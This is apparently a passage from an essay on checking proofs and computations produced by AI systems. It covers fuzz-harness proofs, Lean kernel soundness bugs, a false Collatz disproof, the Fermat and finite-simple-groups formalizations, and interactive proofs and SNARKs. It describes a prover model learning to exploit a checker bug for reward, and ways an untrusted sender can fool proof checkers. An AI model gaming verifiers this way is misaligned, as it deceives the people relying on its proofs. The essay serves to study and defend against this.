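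The project used 239 such harnesses. For each one, a compiler combines the harness and the library into a single program for the RISC-V processor, with added instructions that turn memory errors into crashes. A tool then generates the theorem automatically. In words, it is roughly this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, and for every memory layout and every response of the operating system that the model allows, this compiled program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.*

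Claude wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines each. When it found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. An agent with that freedom could rewrite a library so that it trivially never crashes, so the project penalized patches and logged them all for audit. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that fuzzing is unlikely to find.

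The theorem covers only "this compiled program", which is one RISC-V file, whereas most laptops and phones run versions compiled for other processors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the model has a fixed memory budget, and OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the risks the model leaves out. The theorem also doesn't apply to copies of a library that lack Claude's patches.

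Lim and colleagues are more concerned about the harness, because it usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library. In their small example, a program opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but by mistake it compares the request with the stream's total length. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the number of bytes remaining equals the total length, so the no-crash theorem is true and provable. But if an ordinary program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end.

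For 29 of the libraries, Lim and colleagues measured what share of the functions appear in the real harness. The average was 22.1%, and for the widely used cJSON it was 6.5%. They then had AI agents write broader harnesses, which turn the input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, and the average rose to 89.3%. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses those functions as the documentation requires. Lim and colleagues have published the broader harnesses as a challenge for others to prove. These proofs will be harder because they must hold for call sequences of any length.

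Keles complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean very different things by "formally verified". The 123 libraries are a fair example. The project proved something valuable about each, but somebody who hears that "cJSON is verified" will almost certainly imagine a different theorem from the one that was proved.

### Safety proofs for powerful AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose treating powerful AI like Necula's stranger. AI systems could write code and propose actions, but secure hardware would carry them out only with a machine-checked proof that they meet a specification. Humans would decide on the specifications with help from AI, and AI would never write the proof checker. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. The proof requirement would stop them at every stage, because chips would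 run only certified programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

The proposal is attractive mainly because soundness holds even against a superintelligent sender. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every model of the axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a clever enough adversary may find it. This is right in principle for a fully described machine with finitely many states. But the shortest proof may be far too long to write down, as with other claims that a program has no flaws. Once the description includes people and laboratories, the lack of a proof may only mean that the description is incomplete.

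A more basic objection is that nobody has a usable formal definition of harm. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would need a formal model of the human body. Anthropic and Theorem could rely on a model of RISC-V because engineers write a processor's specification and then build chips to match it. Nobody built human cells to a specification, so any model of them will have gaps, and an AI system that searches for sequences the model classes as safe may well find one that is harmful in a way the model misses. Even with a perfect model, people would still have to agree on which outcomes count as harm, including whether a drug that cures most patients but kills one in 100,000 is harmful.

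Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and point to narrower tasks that are easier to specify, such as securing computers, private messages and critical infrastructure. In many narrow domains, people have already written the rules down, and some of these rules, such as tax rates and speed limits, are easy to put into a formal language. OpenNET reports one success, in which Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

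Other written rules are less complete than they look. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, and an attacker who exploits a memory error may never need to log in, so the definition of "access" has to cover every way an outsider could control the machine. Legal rules have a different problem, because legislators expected judges to interpret them. Many countries' tax laws contain a general rule against artificial arrangements to avoid tax, because they knew that people would comply with the letter of the specific rules and defeat their purpose. A formal version that kept only the specific rules would give an AI system the loopholes that the general rule was meant to close.

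The receiver can sometimes avoid defining harm by listing what is allowed, as Necula's policy does for memory. A DNA synthesis machine could likewise make only sequences from an approved list, and the check would be a simple comparison. Experts would still have to judge each sequence before it went on the list, and the machine would reject harmless new ones. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a dangerous machine with a narrow use. The approach is much less attractive for an AI system that people want for new drug designs or open-ended advice, because hardly anything useful would be on the list.

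In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought that the hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI systems have since become good at both. Lim and colleagues now see deciding what to prove as the bottleneck, and it kept them from covering two important libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. Each library offers more than 2,000 functions, and a harness that covered them all would have been too large for people to review properly.

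## Checking a machine-written proof from a sender who may cheat

Once the receiver has settled the formal statement, checking a proof of it should be mechanical. But a Lean file from a stranger is also a program that runs on the receiver's computer, and Lean has bugs that a determined sender can exploit. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

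An AI system can send a bad proof without bad intentions. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, asked the Lean community for clearer guidance on when to believe proofs from AI systems and from outsiders to mathematics. In the discussion, Niels Voss recalled that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, had turned out to be invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command found no proof, it sometimes inserted a placeholder without warning. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model can learn to exploit a bug like this without anyone intending it.

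### From source file to proof term

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term, which is an expression that has that type. Take the statement "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. So a proof of the whole statement is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts. In Lean it is

`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

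The kernel works out the types of the innermost terms first. Since h proves "A and B", h.2 proves B and h.1 proves A, so the new pair proves "B and A", as the statement requires. If the sender had forgotten to swap the parts, the pair would prove "A and B", and the kernel would reject the term because its type would not match the statement.

People usually write long proofs as commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics and builds the proof term. The elaborator is in effect an untrusted sender inside Lean. Voss describes it as buggy, but most of its bugs do no harm because the kernel checks the finished term.

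The kernel also has to compute. To accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, it evaluates both sides and compares them. In advanced mathematics the expressions can be enormous, so the kernel uses shortcuts to compare them quickly. A mistake in a shortcut can make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

Every proof eventually relies on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty type, and one lets definitions treat different expressions as the same object, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. A sender can add more axioms, including false ones. The placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and Lean treats it as an axiom that can prove anything.

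### Lean's own series of checks

The simplest check is to open the file in an editor and look for two blue ticks beside the theorem. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The ticks protect honest users against unfinished proofs and faulty tactics, but they also appear when the theorem relies on a lemma that has `sorry`, a placeholder, in place of a proof.

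The receiver can catch this by asking Lean to list every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list would have exposed the invalid DeepSeek proofs. It also exposes the short "proof" in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits. The company found the bug behind it while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean can run a calculation in a proof as compiled code and accept the result without checking it. For one text operation, the compiled code gave a different result from Lean's logical definition. The two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The blue ticks appeared, but the axiom list showed a fourth axiom, which Lean adds whenever a proof relies on compiled code.

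The axiom list doesn't help if the sender's code interferes with Lean itself. Voss recalls that in 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote code that produced a proof of `False`, Lean's standard false statement, and left no trace in the axiom list. A program called lean4checker guards against this by running the proofs stored during the build through Lean's kernel again. But it assumes the stored files are correctly formatted, and an attacker can corrupt them. The receiver also has to build the project first, which runs the sender's code. If that code takes over the machine, no later check on that machine is reliable.

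Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI and competitions with large prizes. The receiver writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The sender supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which is meant to keep the sender's code away from the rest of the machine, and exports the definitions and proof terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file, including every definition the statement uses, so a solution that changes the meaning of "prime" or "+" will fail. It also rejects any axiom the receiver hasn't permitted, then runs the proof through the kernel again. With the `--paranoid` option, it also uses several kernels written by different programmers.

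According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the receiver must not have compiled the solution before running the tool, because the sender's code could have altered the challenge file. The documentation also describes a loophole. Suppose a challenge is meant to settle whether a conjecture C is true, and it does this by leaving a blank X and requiring a proof that C holds exactly when X does. The receiver expects X to be "true" or "false", but the sender can fill in C itself and prove that C holds exactly when C does. Comparator accepts this, so someone has to check what the sender put in for X.

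### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let a sender's code make the kernel accept any theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a sender can exploit the bug only if their code runs in the same process as the kernel, where they could already cheat in cruder ways. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the bug didn't affect it.

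Three days after the fix came out, comparator failed a harder test. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

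On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The disproof used two unrelated bugs. Lean users can define new kinds of data, such as lists, and a definition can have parameters, such as the type of item in the list. When the kernel processed certain complicated definitions, it built a simplified version that omitted any parameters the data didn't use, so it never checked them. A sender could hide an ill-formed expression in one of those parameters. Ordinary Lean source couldn't trigger this bug, because the elaborator checks the same parameters, but a sender could write code that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

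Nanoda did check those parameters, but in another kind of expression it failed to confirm the name of a type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Before the fix, nanoda inspected the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected, but wrongly accepted it.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two bugs surfaced so close together because models strong enough to find them had become available.

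The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the kernel bug worked even against comparator. De Moura concludes that independent kernels are still worth using, since it took two different bugs to fool both, but that users need current versions. This conclusion is fair but limited. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof, but only because somebody had reported its bug in time. A sender who finds a new bug in each kernel and tells nobody can still fool a receiver whose software is up to date.

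The choice of theorem also affects whether anyone notices a bug in the checker. A receiver who gets a proof of 0 = 1 knows at once that something is wrong with the checker, and a disproof of a famous conjecture makes experts suspicious. But a sender could have used the same bug to prove any statement, including a technical lemma that everybody expected to be true, and then nobody would have had much reason to look for a bug.

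### What a second kernel adds

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for five ways of getting the official kernel to accept a proof of `False`. AI systems helped find all five. Hulin and Kumar found two, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three, which the company's internal models had found. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

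The three bugs from OpenAI give some idea of how far independent kernels help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel remembered earlier comparisons in a way that made its answers depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs from this, and nanoda rejected both.
- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory and corrupt the kernel's data. Nanoda doesn't use that runtime, so the bug didn't affect it.
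- The kernel sometimes gave a wrong answer when it tested whether an expression was a statement or a piece of data. Nanoda accepted this false proof too. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, would not have.

Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had ported that part of the code from the official kernel. These bugs are a good argument for running several kernels. No single alternative would have caught them all, but for each bug at least one other kernel, in its current version, rejected the false proof or probably would have.

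Checking a proof with several kernels helps less if they share bugs. Suppose each of two kernels has an exploitable bug in one month out of ten. If the bugs are independent, a sender can get false proofs past both kernels in one month out of a hundred. If half of the first kernel's bugs are also in the second, the figure is at least one in twenty. Copied code and shared components make shared bugs more likely. Kernels written in Lean run on the same runtime as the official one, and old versions of a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers had bugs that could make Lean accept false results. Programmers who work separately may also make mistakes implementing the same difficult rule.

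An honest sender is extremely unlikely to hit bugs in both kernels by accident in the same proof, but a cheating sender can search for the bugs one at a time and combine them, as happened in the Collatz disproof.

Lean now also comes with two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, that have proofs of correctness. Such a proof can show that a kernel follows the rules of Lean's logic, but the receiver still has to assume that those rules are consistent. The receiver also has to trust comparator's sandbox and its comparison of the two files, whichever kernels comparator runs.

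Anybody can recheck a proof file whenever a kernel improves, which gives the receiver one lasting advantage over a cheating sender. The Collatz disproof survived for three days. People will check the proof of an important theorem with every future version of every kernel, and a cheating sender's file has to pass all of those checks even though the sender can no longer change it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

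Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced a complete proof in Lean. Dozens of Claude agents had written its 13 million lines in eleven days. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, says the theorem was the last one left to prove on a list of 100 that Freek Wiedijk had set as a challenge for proof assistants twenty years earlier. Buzzard has led a human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024.

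Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how agents worked on a platform that checked each of 29,511 theorems separately, assuming the statements that theorem relied on. Separate checks let many agents work at once, but alone they can't rule out a circle in which two theorems each depend on the other. On the evening of 17 August the platform marked the main theorem as proved. A Claude agent told the team not to call it formalized yet, because nobody had checked the proof as a whole.

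The team recompiled every theorem the next morning, and a day later built the whole proof as a single project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator then checked that the theorem matched a reference file and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, with small published changes to make it faster, also accepted the whole proof.

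A trick at one difficult step could still hide among 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for such a trick by asking an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it flagged, and they only defined a convenient tactic. Such lines were a sensible place to look because the Collatz disproof needed special code to reach the kernel bug. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), ordinary source code doesn't trigger the three bugs that OpenAI's models found, either. The agent could have missed a line, but Buzzard also reports that OpenAI's models had found no soundness problems in the version of Lean that the proof used. He considers a hack extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops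 the mathematics that a real proof needs.

On 26 October, the company Axiom Math announced a still larger proof, of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

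Checking the classification of finite simple groups taught mathematicians more about the published literature than checking Fermat's Last Theorem did. Buzzard had already put the chance that Wiles's proof of Fermat was correct at 99.9%. In the classification, Axiom found many small errors and 34 deviations from the published record that it considered noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for this theorem and used a different one.

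### What a person still has to read

A reader can trust the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading its 13 million lines, but someone needs to read the statement and the definitions it uses, since comparator can only confirm that the sender proved what the challenge file states. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, which a person on Anthropic's team stated in one line. The project also derives the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and many people have read that version.

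The classification takes far more reading, because its statement depends on the definitions of all 18 families and 26 exceptions. If the definition of one family were loose enough to include every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and every kernel would accept its proof.

Intermediate results in a proof also need careful reading, because they can be weaker than their names suggest. Anthropic's project contains theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles that are special cases, just strong enough for Fermat's Last Theorem. The project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. A mathematician reusing one has to read its statement as carefully as if it were new. Timothy Chow argues in Rute's discussion that experts can examine the standard formal statement of a famous conjecture once for everybody, but an average referee would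 find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of some lemma in a new paper matches the original.

The receiver also has to read the result of the check, or trust somebody who has. A clean build of Anthropic's proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Most mathematicians don't own such a machine, so they will believe the theorem because Buzzard and others report that they ran the check and it passed.

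### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers took up this situation in the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match (the four-colour theorem). They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and checked them using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

Thomas Tymoczko asked in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) whether Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the usual sense. He thought proofs had always been surveyable, meaning a mathematician could check every step. Nobody could do that with Appel and Haken's cases. Instead, mathematicians had a report that a certain machine, running a certain program, had given a certain result, and Tymoczko considered this a report of an experiment. If mathematicians accept the theorem,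 he argued, they accept that some mathematical knowledge is empirical, like knowledge in physics.

Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that people can check, and they come to trust him so much that they also accept results they can't follow, with "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" was the same form of argument, even though there are better reasons to trust a computer.

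The comparison fits an AI system that simply announces a theorem. It fits a Lean proof less well, because the receiver trusts a kernel instead of Claude. The kernel is a much smaller program that many people have examined, and the receiver can run another kernel in case the first is wrong. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for that one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed the need to trust those programs with a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

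Tymoczko is still right that the receiver's evidence is partly empirical. The kernel might have a bug, as the events of July and August showed, or the hardware might fail. But ordinary mathematics also relies on such evidence. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on a calculator relies on the calculator, and someone who reads a long proof relies on remembering correctly that the early chapters were sound. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability matters because it lets people check that they have a proof, and is not part of what a proof is. On this view, computers have changed how people check proofs without changing the concept of proof.

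The classification supports Teller. Hardly anybody could survey its 15,000 pages, and mathematicians accepted the theorem long before a computer had checked it. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use its history to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. If mathematicians knew the theorem then, they knew it through the testimony of many specialists who had each checked a part. The Lean proof replaces much of that testimony with a test that anybody with a large enough computer can repeat. It seems odd to deny that the Lean proof gives us knowledge when the older, weaker evidence was enough.

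A reader who surveys a proof also learns why the theorem is true, and perhaps a method to use elsewhere, but a successful run of comparator provides neither. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude listed "Not readable as mathematics" among its faults. The agents had removed their notes before release, and about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word. Mathlib, whose rules require contributors to understand everything an AI system has written for them, could not accept the proof in this form. Buzzard's grant, which runs until 2029, partly pays for a document that will let people explore a modern proof of the theorem, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

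## Checking a long computation by asking random questions

Few people will rent a 96-core machine for six hours to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most would rather have good evidence that the check succeeded than repeat it, and so would anyone who pays somebody else to run a long computation.

A receiver can get such evidence by asking the sender random questions. If the receiver chose its questions by a fixed rule, the sender could work out the whole exchange beforehand and send it as a document. That document would be an ordinary certificate, so the exchange could prove only claims in NP, the class of claims with short certificates. If the receiver chooses its questions at random, the document would have to answer every series of questions that might come up, and it would usually be far too long to write.

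### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the central method, the sum-check protocol, around 1990. It lets a sender prove the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables.

Take g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y. Its values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the sum is 11. The sender and receiver work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The receiver wants to confirm the sum but is willing to calculate g only once.

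The sender begins by adding over y and leaving x open:

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + (3X + 3) = 5X + 3.

The receiver puts 0 and 1 into 5X + 3, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11. It doesn't yet know whether 5X + 3 is the right formula, so it picks a random challenge from 0 to 100, say 10, where the formula gives 53. The sender must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 53, a claim with one fewer variable.

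The sender then supplies g(10, Y) = 20 + 13Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 33, which add up to 53. The receiver picks another random challenge, say 7, and the formula gives 111, or 10 modulo 101. No variables remain, so the receiver calculates g(10, 7) itself. It gets 20 + 70 + 21 = 111, also 10 modulo 101, so it accepts.

Now suppose the sender claims that the sum is 12. It can't send 5X + 3, because 3 and 8 don't add up to 12, but it could send 6X + 3.

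| | Claim of 11 | Claim of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 3 | 6X + 3 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Value at challenge 10 | 53 | 63 |
| Second message | 20 + 13Y | 20 + 23Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 20 + 33 = 53 | 20 + 43 = 63 |
| Value at challenge 7 | 10 | 80 |
| Receiver's own g(10, 7) | 10, accept | 10, reject |

A different lie would hardly have improved the sender's chances. The receiver rejects any message that isn't of the form aX + b. Two different formulas of that form agree for at most one value of X modulo 101, since their difference is also of that form and equals zero at most once. Any false formula the sender chooses therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of agreeing with 5X + 3 at the challenge. If it does agree, the sender can answer honestly from then on. If it doesn't, the sender has to defend another false sum in the second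 round, where its chance of success is again at most 1/101. Its total chance of success is at most 2/101, just under 2%. For n variables, each with exponent at most d, and a prime p in place of 101, the same argument gives a bound of nd/p.

This bound holds only if the sender can't predict the challenges. A sender who knew that the first challenge would be 10 could send 90X + 62. At 0 and 1 this gives 62 and 51, which add up to 12 modulo 101. At 10 it gives 53, the true value, so the sender could answer honestly from there and get the false claim accepted every time.

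The receiver saves almost no work with two variables, but with 50, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, while the receiver only reads 50 short messages and calculates g once. If g has no exponents above 1 and the prime is about 2⁶¹, a false claim has less than a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of passing. The prime must also be larger than any possible total, because different totals can be equal modulo a smaller prime, as 11 and 112 are modulo 101.

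### What a conversation can prove

With the sum-check protocol, a sender can prove that something does not exist even when nobody knows a short certificate for its absence. The sender and receiver first turn a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The polynomial is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all inputs is the number of solutions, which is 3 for "x or y".

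To prove that a formula has no solution, the sender proves that the sum is 0. Once somebody had translated the question into a formula, the sender could use this method to convince the boss of Meta that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other. The sender would first have to add up an astronomical number of terms.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP contains the questions for which a sender can use an interactive proof to convince a polynomial-time receiver of every true "yes" answer, with only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer using memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it runs. It includes all of NP and co-NP, and questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length.

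Soundness holds against every sender, but completeness requires an honest sender who can solve the problem. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, every known method takes exponential time. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum described a more practical protocol, in which the honest sender does only polynomial work on a polynomial-time computation. If the computation consists of relatively few successive layers, the receiver does much less work than it would take to run the computation.

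Both results need a full description of the computation. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult a source with unknown inner workings, such as a human judge.

The exchange also isn't transferable in Easwaran's sense, for the same reason as the Miller–Rabin test. An onlooker can't tell from a transcript whether the challenges were random or chosen to suit a formula like 90X + 62.

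### How encoding spreads an error

A receiver who samples twenty steps of an ordinary proof will probably miss a single false one. In the early 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others showed that senders can rewrite proofs so that sampling works. Their result, the PCP theorem, takes its name from "probabilistically checkable proof". In symbols,

NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)).

To check an NP claim of length n, the receiver tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and uses the results to choose which bits of the proof to read. The number of bits read is the same however long the claim is. If the claim is true, some proof of length polynomial in n always passes. If the claim is false, every proof fails at least half the time, and the receiver can repeat the test to reduce the chance of accepting it.

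The sum-check example already contains the main idea. The first message, 5X + 3, encodes two partial sums, 3 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1. Suppose the sender writes out the formula's values at all 101 positions. If it changes the 8 to a 9, the formula becomes 6X + 3, which agrees with the old one only at X = 0. Changing one of the two sums therefore makes 100 of the 101 values wrong, and a receiver who looks at a random position will almost certainly land on a wrong one.

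Longer lists need higher powers of X. The sender can encode 1,000 numbers as a polynomial with exponents up to 999 and write out its values at a million positions. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than 999 positions, so lists that differ in even one number have encodings that differ at more than 99.9% of positions.

A cheating sender might write down a list that isn't an encoding, so the receiver tests whether random groups of entries are consistent with each other. In the example with two numbers, it can check that the entries at three equally spaced positions lie on a straight line. If nearly all such tests would pass, the list must match a genuine encoding in nearly all entries, and the receiver is unlikely to read one that differs.

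The receiver also has to test whether the encoded computation followed the rules. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how to express such rules as polynomials, using the calculation of 2² as an example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Earlier column used | 1 | 1 | 2 |

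A column is valid if its exponent is 0 and its result is 1, or if it follows from the column named in its last row. In the latter case, the base must stay the same, the exponent must rise by 1, and the result must equal the earlier result times the base. (Column 1 doesn't use its last entry.)

Gabbay represents truth as 0 and falsehood as a positive number. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. In column 3, the starting case gives 2² + 3² = 13, and the step from column 2 gives 0. Their product is 0, so the column is valid. If a sender changes the 4 to a 5, the starting case gives 20 and the step gives 1, so the product is 20. The whole table is valid if the total over all columns is 0, and sum-check can confirm such a total without the receiver reading every column.

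These rules work for ordinary numbers but would be unsafe modulo 101, where 10² + 1² is 0. Practical systems avoid such cancellations by multiplying the separate conditions by random numbers before adding them.

The translation from program to polynomial is part of the trusted base, because the programmer who writes the rules can leave one out. If the programmer forgot to require that the result in the starting column be 1, a sender could put 5 there, continue with 10 and 20, and pass every later check with a proof that 2² = 20.

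### From a conversation to a short proof

The rewritten proof is usually longer than the original, so the receiver doesn't want to download it. But the sender has to commit to it before learning which positions the receiver will read. Otherwise, the sender could make up each entry to suit the question.

A commitment, like the one that Avni and colleagues use for audits, solves this problem. The sender uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long. It computes a fingerprint for each entry of the proof, then for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains, which it sends to the receiver. When the receiver asks for an entry, the sender sends it with the neighbouring fingerprints on the path to the top. For a million entries this takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. To change an entry afterwards, the sender would have to find two different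 pieces of data with the same fingerprint, which nobody knows how to do for a good hash function.

The sender can also compute each challenge itself, without the receiver, by applying the hash function to the claim and everything it has sent so far. If it changes a message to suit the challenge, the challenge changes too. The whole exchange then fits into one short, transferable message that anyone can check later.

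Cryptographers call such a message a SNARG, for "succinct non-interactive argument". The more familiar name SNARK adds "of knowledge", which means the proof shows that the sender has the supporting data, such as the factors of a number, and not only that such data exist.

When a hash function replaces the receiver in choosing the challenge, a cheating sender can make unlimited attempts without anyone seeing the failures. In the example modulo 101, it can try different false first messages until the hash function produces a challenge that lets it escape detection, which takes about a hundred attempts. Practical systems therefore need a far smaller chance of error. Designers usually aim for 128 bits of security, so that a successful forgery should take about 2¹²⁸ steps of computation.

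Soundness also has a different meaning here. In the original sum-check protocol, even a sender with infinite computing power has at most a 2/101 chance of convincing the receiver that the sum is 12. With a SNARK, convincing proofs of false claims normally exist, and the receiver relies on nobody being able to find one. Cryptographers use "proof" for soundness against every sender and "argument" for soundness against senders who can't break some cryptographic assumption. They don't apply this distinction consistently, and blockchain companies call nearly all arguments proofs. If P equals NP, senders could find matching fingerprints efficiently and the arguments described here would no longer be secure, but sum-check with a live receiver would be as sound as before.

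In principle, someone who has run Lean's kernel on the Fermat proof could publish a SNARK of that run, and mathematicians could check the SNARK on a laptop. They would have to trust the kernel, the polynomial rules that describe the kernel's computation, and a cryptographic assumption. Generating the SNARK would take far more computation than the original check, but only one person would have to generate it.

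Ethereum's developers want to use SNARKs in much this way, so that computers on the network can check a batch of transactions without repeating them. Kadianakis (2025) describes rapid progress in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. According to ETHPanda's Chinese translation, *zkEVM 竞速结束*, the time to prove a batch fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds within nine months, and the cost by a factor of 45.

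### What AI has done to the assumptions

Many of the shortest SNARKs rely on elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Given a point G and a whole number k, a computer can quickly calculate kG, the sum of k copies of G. Finding k from G and kG is the discrete logarithm problem. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the standard attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. In a typical system, the people who set it up choose a secret number s, publish multiples of G such as sG and s²G, and delete s. Anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can recover s and forge proofs of false claims.

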